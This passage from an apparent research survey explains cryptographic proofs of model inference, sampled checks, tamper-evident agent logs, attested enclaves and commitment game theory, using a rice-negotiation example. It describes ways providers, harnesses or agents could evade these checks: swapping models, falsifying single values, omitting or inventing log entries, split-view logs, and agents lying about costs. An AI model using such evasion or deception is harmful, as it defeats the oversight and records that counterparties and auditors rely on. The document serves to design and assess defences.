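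The provider also has to serve the integer version to its customers. If it serves the ordinary version but proves the integer one, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest provider cannot then prove its own reply. Song points out that these failures can also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden internal values.

### Sumcheck and lookups

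The prover runs the model and commits to the trace, the list of intermediate values (activations) that the model computes on the way to its answer. It then proves that each layer's activations follow from the previous layer's activations and the committed weights.

Most of this work consists of multiplying weights by activations and adding the products. Suppose four weights are 2, 1, 3 and 1, and the activations they multiply are 1, 4, 2 and 5. The sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 17. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier confirm this without seeing either list. It repeatedly folds each list in half, replacing each number in the first half with

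first + r × (its partner in the second half − first)

where r is a random number chosen by the verifier.

1. The prover works out what the sum would be after folding, for any r. Here it is r² + 4r + 6, and the prover sends this formula.
2. Setting r to 0 gives the first half's share of the sum, 6, and setting it to 1 gives the second half's share, 11. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
3. The verifier picks r = 3. The formula gives 27, which is now the claim to be checked. The weights fold to 5 and 1 and the activations to 4 and 7, and 5 × 4 + 1 × 7 is indeed 27.
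4. They fold again. The prover's new formula is −12r² − r + 20, and its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 7, which add up to 27. The verifier picks r = 2, which gives −30.
5. The lists have now shrunk to one number each, −3 and 10, whose product is −30. The prover shows that these numbers follow from the committed lists, using a type of commitment that allows this without opening the lists.

If the prover had claimed that the sum was 18, it could have sent r² + 5r + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. But at r = 3 this formula gives 30, while the real lists fold to 27, so the prover would have another false claim to defend. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of r, and Sable picks r from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Because each round halves the lists, a million products need only twenty rounds.

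Rounding and some other steps are not sums, so provers handle them with lookups. A public table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair in its trace appears in the table. If the trace uses row A twice and row B once, then

1/(x − A) + 1/(x − A) + 1/(x − B) = 2/(x − A) + 1/(x − B)

The left side lists the pairs in the trace, and the right side counts how often each table row occurs. The verifier checks the equation at a random x. A false pair C would add 1/(x − C) to the left side, and no table row could match that term.

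Large models make this harder. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, about 2.1 billion in Sable, so a false pair used exactly p times would add p/(x − C), which is zero modulo p. A proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, enough for this to happen. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

### Costs since 2024

Newer systems have made full proofs for large models more practical than two earlier assessments suggested. In 2024, zkLLM, by Sun, Li and Zhang, took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, and call such proofs impractical. In 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full proofs for large models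 still appeared infeasible.

The 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but Wang and colleagues prove a whole transcript at once. A language model's calculation for each token uses only the text before it, so one pass over the finished transcript repeats the calculations for all the tokens. Their system also covers the agent's tool calls. It proved a run of a real coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

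*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers every generated token. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and reached 1,855 a minute with the work split across several machines. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but two other systems handle much larger models.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
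| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One pass through the model | 803 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | All generated tokens | About 0.34 s per token |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | A 512-token transcript | 0.40 s per token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s, or 0.02 s per token |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | About 0.01 s per token in the window |

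The hardware differs, so these times are only roughly comparable. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping rule. For 4,096 tokens, generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That would be 6.4% of the $1.00 to be gained from trading a kilogram of rice, but a negligible share of the $7.35 million order in the gateway study. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

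Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. This doesn't matter for an open model, but it rules out Sable for a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference as a way for a provider to commit to a model and show that that model produced each response. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion per token.

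According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next output token, which must be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes as a complete, shorter reply.

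The default setting would therefore be of little use to the rice buyer, because a price such as $1.80 can span several tokens and the proof would cover only one. The optional setting would cover the whole price, but the buyer would need to know how loose the standard is, because it might accept a different price that the model rated almost as highly.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU. This counts the tokens in the window. Processing a window takes about nine seconds of GPU time and by default proves one token of output. The prover handles windows in batches of 24, and a batch takes nearly four minutes.

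Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Making proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. An earlier system, VerInf, was much slower on the same model. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that VerInf needed 14.3 hours and 93.6 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens, though on a small desktop machine.

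Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The release includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Trail of Bits exploited a mismatch of this kind in Google's checking program.

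FlashProve and Sable both build their commitments from hash functions, not discrete logarithms.

### Checking a random sample

A provider can avoid most of the work of proving an answer by proving only a random sample of the computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to its whole trace in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random value in the output layer and recomputes it from the committed weights and the values that fed into it. It then does the same for one of those input values, chosen at random, and continues back to the prompt. The client follows a path because the differences between models showed up mainly in the late layers, so a check of one random value would often land in an early layer and miss them.

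Making such a proof takes milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the method always caught a model that behaved very differently from the committed one, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. But a server could falsify one value and compute the rest correctly. In a layer of 4,096 values, a random path would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of checking the false one. The openings also reveal some of the weights.

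Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, commits to the trace, and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. If half the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the fault is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a cheating provider could privately try up to 2⁶⁴ versions of its commitment to find one whose sample misses the fault. Song uses three groups of 105 checks, 315 in total. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the computation equally reliably would take 2,073 checks in total.

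With 315 checks, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the system is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects nearly all of the computation. But Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output, and a dishonest negotiator may need to change only the price.

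The system is also at an early stage. Song tested a version with 153 checks on a model with 0.6 billion weights, and it took about 570 seconds to prove a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate. The test on a 4-billion-weight model used only six checks, far too few for security. Nobody has yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge.

Song suggests that providers keep the average cost down by committing to every reply but proving only a random 1% of them. An agent that cheats once would then escape detection 99% of the time, so the penalty would have to be about 100 times its gain to deter cheating. For a seller that gains $0.30 by altering an offer, the penalty would be about $30.

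### Comparing with a reference run

Someone who has the model's weights can check a reply by running the model again. Two honest runs may not match exactly because of floating-point differences, so Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the reply departs from a trusted run. In their method, Token-DiFR, the software adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so both add the same noise.

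Suppose the scores for "1.70" and "1.80" are 5.0 and 4.8, treating each price as one token, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the software should pick "1.80". If the provider's reply contains "1.70" instead, the penalty is 0.3, the difference between the totals. The verifier averages these penalties over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

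More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the advertised model from a copy rounded to 4 bits. It had more trouble detecting a slight change in the amount of randomness when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. The provider does no extra work, and verification is fairly quick because the verifier can process the whole reply at once.

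The method is less suited to checking a single offer. An offer may be much shorter than 300 tokens, and replacing one price with another that has nearly the same total would look like an ordinary rounding difference. The verifier also needs the hidden instructions. In a negotiation, these often contain the reservation price, so an auditor trusted by both sides could make the comparison but the buyer could not.

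A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send compressed records of the model's activations. It can detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens, but doesn't check how the provider chose the text. The provider could write the reply itself, run the advertised model over it, and send records that match perfectly. Attested hardware, the main rival to all these methods, requires neither a compute-heavy proof nor a second run, but users have to trust the chip's maker.

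### The right model can still lie

A proof of inference identifies the policy that produced a message but does not show that the message is true. If the seller's committed instructions are to state falsely that the rice cost $1.60, the model may output that claim, and the proof will still pass. But the proof would stop the seller from later blaming the lie on a different model.

Knowing which model is running also lets people rely on earlier tests. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by FAR.AI, reports that proving which version is running received considerable attention, because an auditor could then tell whether the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated. For a negotiating agent, the evaluation would also have to cover the instructions, because testing the weights with neutral instructions would reveal little about an agent told to bluff.

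South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe how the owner of a hidden model can prove that the model achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score on a particular set of inputs. Suppose everyone agrees on what counts as a lie, and a seller proves that its agent told none in 300 randomly chosen practice negotiations. The agent might still lie in about 1% of such negotiations, because an agent that does so has roughly a 5% chance of telling no lies in 300. A real opponent may also say things that never came up in the practice negotiations.

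Proving that an agent never lies, whatever it reads, is much harder. A Qwen model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could test them all, so the proof would have to be a general argument about the weights.

Even simple properties are hard to prove for every input. Sable's integer model is undefined if certain internal numbers become too large. Solberg found no such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but notes that someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that causes one. This property at least has an exact definition, whereas whether "the rice cost me $1.60" is a lie depends on the invoice, which is not in the weights.

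Checking each action as it happens, as the travel contract does, avoids having to prove anything about all inputs. It works only for actions the contract can define, so it can stop an agent from selling below a fixed price but not from lying about what the rice cost.

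## Tamper-evident logs and attested hardware

A proof about one message doesn't show what else an agent sent. The rice seller's agent could commit to different minimum prices for different buyers, and its owner could later delete an awkward offer from the record. A tamper-evident log makes both harder, because people can add entries but can't alter or remove them without detection. Attested hardware instead provides evidence of which program handled the data.

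### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash, so hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ). A toy rule can replace SHA-256 to make the chain easy to compute by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 5, adds the new price in cents, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0, and the seller's agent logs three asking prices. The last column shows the correct hashes if the seller's owner later changes the second price to $1.75.

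| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask $1.80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2. Ask $1.70 | 3 | 8 |
| 3. Ask $1.60 | 78 | 6 |

If the owner changes only the price, the stored hash of 3 no longer fits the second entry. Replacing it with 8 makes the third entry fail. The owner can then replace 78 with 6, and the whole chain is consistent again. The buyer can detect this only if it kept the original final hash, 78. (With the toy rule, the owner could easily find a different price that still leads to 78. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.)

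Someone other than the log's owner therefore has to hold a recent hash, called a checkpoint. The seller's agent could include the latest hash in each message to the buyer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain instead. Gopalakrishna uses a hash chain for the proof gateway's log, whose entries contain commitments and results but never the amount of an order. In a test, the software detected a change to one entry. It would not have detected the change if someone had also rebuilt all the later hashes, unless an outsider had kept a checkpoint.

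### Certificate Transparency

Checking a chain means reading every entry since the checkpoint. Large public logs avoid this by using Merkle trees. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates. A certificate states which encryption key belongs to a website, and browsers accept certificates from companies called certification authorities. If an authority issues a false certificate, an impostor can pose as a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs that the bank can search for certificates it never requested. The logs don't stop an authority from doing this, but they make it likely that someone will notice.

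Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to log their certificates. According to DigiCert, which sells certificates, Google's rules for Chrome require authorities to log all certificates of the usual kind by 15 June 2026. Google also checks whether the logs are available, include the certificates they should, and remain consistent, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025).

A log's operator can prove two things with a few hashes. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log and works like opening one leaf of a Merkle tree. A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

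Suppose a log grows from four entries to seven. The old root, k, covers the first four entries, and another hash, l, covers the three new ones. The new root is the hash of k and l together. A user who kept k needs only l to recompute the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match the operator's new root.

If the user's old copy had three entries, the proof needs four hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, and one for entries 5 to 7. The user combines the hashes for entries 1 to 3 to get the old root, then combines all four to get the new root. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first three entries, so those entries can't have changed. Even for a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

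Logs don't last forever. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the certification authority Let's Encrypt would shut its older logs on 28 February 2026 and write only to logs with a newer design. An agent that may need its evidence years later should keep its own copy of the entry, the proof and the signed checkpoint.

### Split views and witnesses

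A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log and show each buyer only one. The rice seller's sealed price floor could be $1.10 in one version and $1.70 in the other, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view defeats their checks, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Once two versions of the log differ, no consistency proof can connect them, so the operator has to keep the two groups of users apart forever. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of users' encryption keys, therefore calls a forked view "permanent and easily detectable". But users detect it by comparing checkpoints, and two buyers who don't know each other have no occasion to compare theirs.

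Independent witnesses can compare a log's checkpoints on behalf of users. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds witnesses to a service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. Each witness stores only the latest checkpoint it has seen from the log. It signs a new one only if the operator provides a consistency proof showing that the new log extends the old one. Users reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

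Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. But Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. It could sign both checkpoints with its own witness and get the second signature for each from a different outside witness. Requiring three signatures out of four would prevent this, because at least two witnesses would have to sign both checkpoints, at least one of them outside Geomys. The service could still run with one witness offline. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* calls for more independent organisations to run witnesses.

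Witnesses check only that new entries are added to the log without changing old ones. They don't look for false or conflicting entries, so Valsorda warns that logs are useless unless someone monitors them. An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest one. A rice buyer who receives a proof that a floor of $1.70 is in the log still has to search for other entries under the seller's name.

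### False entries and missing entries

A log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, any more than a commitment can.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain on a harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and usually writes the record of what it did. They made the harness keep false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

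Records can also be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, although everything they did contain was true.

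Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A second flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that making a log harder to tamper with cannot reveal actions that were left out of it. Suppose a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm, and the agent's signed log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log would be identical in either case, so no test that reads only the log can confirm the firm's claim. Signatures and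 outside checkpoints do not help, because they cover only the entries the agent submitted.

Disproving such a claim is easier, since one unapproved email is enough. Likewise, if the rice seller says it gave every buyer the same floor, two buyers with different signed floors can disprove that, though the seller's own log can never confirm it.

A second record from an independent party can reveal omissions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, while the firm's mail server recorded four. An auditor still can't say that the agent broke the rule, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account.

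Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of its messages to the model and its actions on the computer. For runs with one company's model, they fixed all the rules for comparing the two records before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

### Who writes the record

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Several newer systems have someone else write or sign the record.

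*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service that receives an agent's request writes the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a log with witnesses. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

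Figuera acknowledges gaps in the system. An agent that uses only services outside it leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the company running the agent. The log might also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and those ten would still pass their checks. As of mid-2026, no service had adopted Sello.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines billing for language models. A broker that passes requests to model providers could charge for one request twice and leave out another, so that the total looks right. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the broker and the provider both sign a record of each request they hand over. Either can send its copy directly to an auditor, who compares the copies with the bill.

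The table compares these systems with the gateway and four others that Figuera describes.

| System | Who writes or signs the record | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform running the agent | That platform |
| Pipelock | A separate program run by the agent's operator | The operator |
| Signet | The agent's side and the server it calls | The server, and whoever edits the list of valid keys |
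| PunkGo | Software on the owner's own computer | The owner's computer |
| Proof gateway (Gopalakrishna) | The gateway | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Outside record (Dai and colleagues) | The environment around the harness | Whoever runs that environment |
| Sello (Figuera) | The service that receives the request | The service, and the log to return every receipt |
| TokenProv (Du and colleagues) | Both sides of each handover | At least one side to produce its copy |

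In a negotiation, the other party is well placed to keep a second log. If a rice buyer and seller sign every message and each keeps the other's signed messages, neither can hide an offer it made by deleting its own copy. But the buyer still has no record of what the seller told anyone else.

### How attestation works

A log records what happened, but two negotiators may also want a neutral program to process facts that they won't show each other. For example, the program could take the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum, and output only the midpoint or a statement that no deal is possible. If it runs on the seller's computer, the buyer needs to know that the seller hasn't replaced it with a program that leaks the buyer's maximum.

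Attested hardware is a processor with an isolated area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the computer should not be able to read or change. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, say its benefits are confidence that the stated program ran and secrecy for the program's data. The buyer can check the program before sending anything.

1. Both sides read the program's code and compute the hash of the finished program. This hash is the expected measurement.
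2. The buyer sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The processor measures the program it has actually loaded. It signs a report containing that measurement, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
4. The buyer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the random number is its own, and that the two measurements match.
5. The buyer encrypts its limit with the program's public key, so that only the program can read it.

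The random number stops the seller from reusing an old report. The matching measurement shows which program is running, but the buyer still has to judge whether that program is designed to deceive or contains errors.

The seller might also restart the program from an earlier saved state, enter one floor after another against the same sealed limit, and work out the limit from the answers. Du and colleagues guard against restarts by having the enclave sign a hash of its state before and after each step. A separate mechanism confirms that each step continues from the latest state.

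Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the guarantees of current hardware, and chipmakers generally don't promise to prevent such attacks. This matters a great deal when the seller owns the machine, because a seller who extracted the processor's signing key could produce a valid report for a program that wasn't running in an enclave. The buyer is safer if the enclave is in the data centre of a company with no stake in the deal, although the buyer then has to trust that company.

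### Tying an attestation to a proof

A range proof shows that a sealed number is within a limit, and an attestation shows which program was running. Sending both doesn't show that the program sealed that number. A cheater could take a genuine attestation from one order and attach it to a range proof about a false amount for another. Gopalakrishna's construction ties the attestation to the range proof.

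1. The gateway issues a single-use number for the order.
2. A program in the enclave reads the order's amount and commits to it.
3. The processor signs a report that includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the single-use number and the order reference. The report therefore doesn't fit any other commitment.
4. The program makes the range proof with a hash of the report in its Fiat–Shamir challenge. The proof therefore doesn't fit any other report.
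5. The gateway checks the report, the measurement, the single-use number and the proof, and records a hash of the report in its log.

The governance team signs the expected measurement as well as the rule, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own program.

Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock authority, which signs imitation reports with a key that anyone can work out. The tests show that the software accepts matching reports and proofs and rejects mismatched ones, but not whether real hardware is secure. They also exposed a problem in an early version. The program always included a report, but the gateway expected one only if the governance team had registered a measurement, so every honest proof failed when no measurement was registered.

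The construction also assumes that the enclave receives the right data. Enclaves on Amazon's cloud service have no network connection of their own, so all their data comes through the surrounding computer. If that computer reported a $12.5 million order as $7.35 million, the approved program would run correctly and prove that $7.35 million was within the cap.

To prevent this, the enclave needs an encrypted connection to the order database that the surrounding computer can't read or alter. The measured program must also contain information identifying the real database, or the computer could connect it to a fake one. The computer could then only delay or block the data. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not yet tested it on real hardware. The connection also would not correct a false entry in the database.

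### Secrets that disappear without a deal

Sealing an idea doesn't solve the problem of selling it, because an investor won't pay without seeing the idea and may no longer need to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two bargain. If both accept a price, the enclave's program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the whole session, including the knowledge of the invention that a human negotiator would retain.

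A zero-knowledge proof could establish specific facts about the invention, but the investor would have to know which facts to ask for. The paper gives the example of a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift and receives an elephant.

In the model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's help, and the inventor could earn a share α of that alone. Without an enclave, the inventor reveals nothing and earns αω. With a secure enclave, the agents split the extra value equally, which gives a price of (1 + α)ω/2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is then the only equilibrium. If the invention is worth $1 million and the inventor could earn $400,000 alone, the price is $700,000, and each side gains $300,000 compared with no deal.

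The model allows for imperfect hardware by splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that at least k providers must collude to steal it. Suppose there is a probability p of detecting each provider's breach, and each colluder pays a penalty C if anyone detects any of them. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a $100,000 penalty, the limit is $2.1 million. If the chance of detection is 1%, the limit falls to about $9,200. The protection therefore depends heavily on detecting breaches, and an attacker with physical access may leave little trace. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor should reveal only a part worth up to that amount.

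Agents can also make mistakes, so the investor gives its agent a maximum budget. In one worked example, this cap lets the agent's pricing errors grow by half before the investor expects to lose money.

An agent can still have reasons to lie when an enclave removes the fear of theft. In the model, the share α is known. If the inventor's agent could instead exaggerate what the inventor would earn alone, it could push up the price, just as a rice seller can by exaggerating its cost.

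Agents also have to recognise when it is safe to reveal a secret. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. A judge model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
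| It was in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A passing attestation increased disclosure in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.237 to 0.640), and reduced it in three, including GPT-4o. On average, the bare claim had a much larger effect than the passing attestation, which is worrying because anyone can make such a claim.

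The attestations were simulated and no agent ran in an enclave, so the experiment measures how models react to evidence, not whether they can check it. The owner's software can check a real attestation report before giving the agent any secret. This protects the invention from a false claim of security, but an agent that stays too guarded may still lose the deal.

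## When being bound helps, and when it harms

An agent that proves which program it runs gives up some freedom to change its mind. Whether it gains from this depends on how others respond. Game theorists often illustrate this with chicken, in which two drivers, Alice and Bob, race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
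|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each goes straight with probability 3/13, so they crash about 5% of the time and each gets an average payoff of about 1.5.

Now suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it. Leskelä uses this example in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Alice can no longer swerve, so Bob gets 0 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't. He swerves, and Alice gets 5. She has gained by losing an option, which is Schelling's central point about commitment. The Nobel Prize background paper (2005) on his work gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat.

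The tactic fails if Bob doesn't see the wheel fly out, or sees it too late. It also fails if he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, in which case both drivers get −10.

### Moving first, and being seen to

Economists call the player who commits first the Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that sets its strategy before a rival responds. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) applies the idea to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that their creators can't control once they are running. Deploying such a contract amounts to removing some of one's own moves from the game tree. Being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract that commits them to nothing.

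This assumes that the follower sees the leader's commitment perfectly. Suppose a rice seller chooses which grade to ship, and the buyer then places a large or small order. The payoffs are in dollars, with the seller's first.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Good rice** | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **Poor rice** | 6, −1 | 4, 1 |

If the buyer can see the grade, the seller ships good rice and earns $5. Otherwise, the seller always earns $1 more by shipping poor rice. The buyer expects poor rice and places a small order, which leaves both worse off.

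Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even a slight chance of error can remove the leader's advantage. Suppose the buyer tests the rice and the test is wrong 1% of the time. If the buyer is certain that the seller ships good rice, it will attribute any bad result to error and place the large order anyway, so the seller can earn $6 by shipping poor rice. If neither randomises, the only equilibrium is poor rice and a small order, just as if there were no test.

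Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the advantage largely survives if the players can randomise. In one equilibrium of this example, the seller ships good rice 99% of the time, and the buyer places a large order after every good result and after 49% of bad ones. The seller averages $4.99, which approaches $5 as the test improves. Maggi gave a different reply in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). If the buyer doesn't know how much good rice costs this seller, a bad result may mean that the seller finds poor rice more profitable, so the buyer has a reason to take the result seriously.

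Cryptographic checks have a negligible error rate, so Bagwell's argument barely applies to them. But a similar problem arises when checking is costly, because a buyer who is certain of the result has no reason to pay for the check.

### Which tools can deter

A British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses these letters to show why the content of a commitment matters. The possibility that a letter orders retaliation may deter an enemy, but the enemy can't respond to a particular letter's orders without knowing them.

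A hash commitment has the same limitation. Like the rice seller's sealed ask, it can't deter anyone until the sender opens it.

A seller could commit to a pricing program and give the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that the program never accepts less than $1.80, whatever the buyer says. The buyer then knows the part of the policy that affects its own choice, while the rest stays hidden. This works only if some mechanism also ensures that the seller uses the committed program for the sale.

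| What the seller provides before the buyer bids | What the buyer knows about the limit | What happens if the seller accepts $1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of its pricing program | Nothing | The buyer may later detect a breach, if the seller opens the hash |
| The hash and a proof that the program never accepts less than $1.80 | The limit in the program | The sale is evidence of a breach, but goes ahead |
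| The same proof, with a forfeit for any sale below $1.80 | The limit and the forfeit | The seller pays the forfeit |
| The same proof, with attested software that alone can release the rice | The limit, and that the software enforces it | The software refuses the sale |

A proof of inference normally arrives with the model's answer, so it can't influence a buyer who has already bid. It helps deter a buyer only if the buyer knew beforehand what the model would do and that the seller would have to use it.

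### Commitments that depend on the other side

Throwing out her steering wheel commits Alice whatever Bob does. Agents can also make commitments that depend on what the other side does. Suppose the rice buyer and seller agree on a price of $1.50 and are supposed to send the rice and the money at the same time. The rice costs the seller $1.00 and is worth $2.00 to the buyer. The seller's payoff again comes first.

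| | Buyer pays | Buyer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends the rice** | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.00, 2.00 |
| **Seller keeps the rice** | 1.50, −1.50 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by not delivering, whatever the other side does, so there is no trade. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the players submit computer programs that can read each other's text.

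1. The seller submits a program that says: "If the other program has the same text as this one, deliver. Otherwise, don't."
2. The buyer submits an identical program.
3. A computer runs both programs. Each finds that the texts match, so both sides deliver and gain $0.50.
4. If the buyer instead submits a program that keeps the money, the texts no longer match. The seller's program keeps the rice, and the buyer gains nothing.

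Neither side can do better by changing its program, so delivery is an equilibrium even though the parties trade only once. The programs also avoid an endless loop in which each tries to predict the other. No general method can predict what every program will do, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that no such method is needed to check whether someone has deployed exactly the specified contract.

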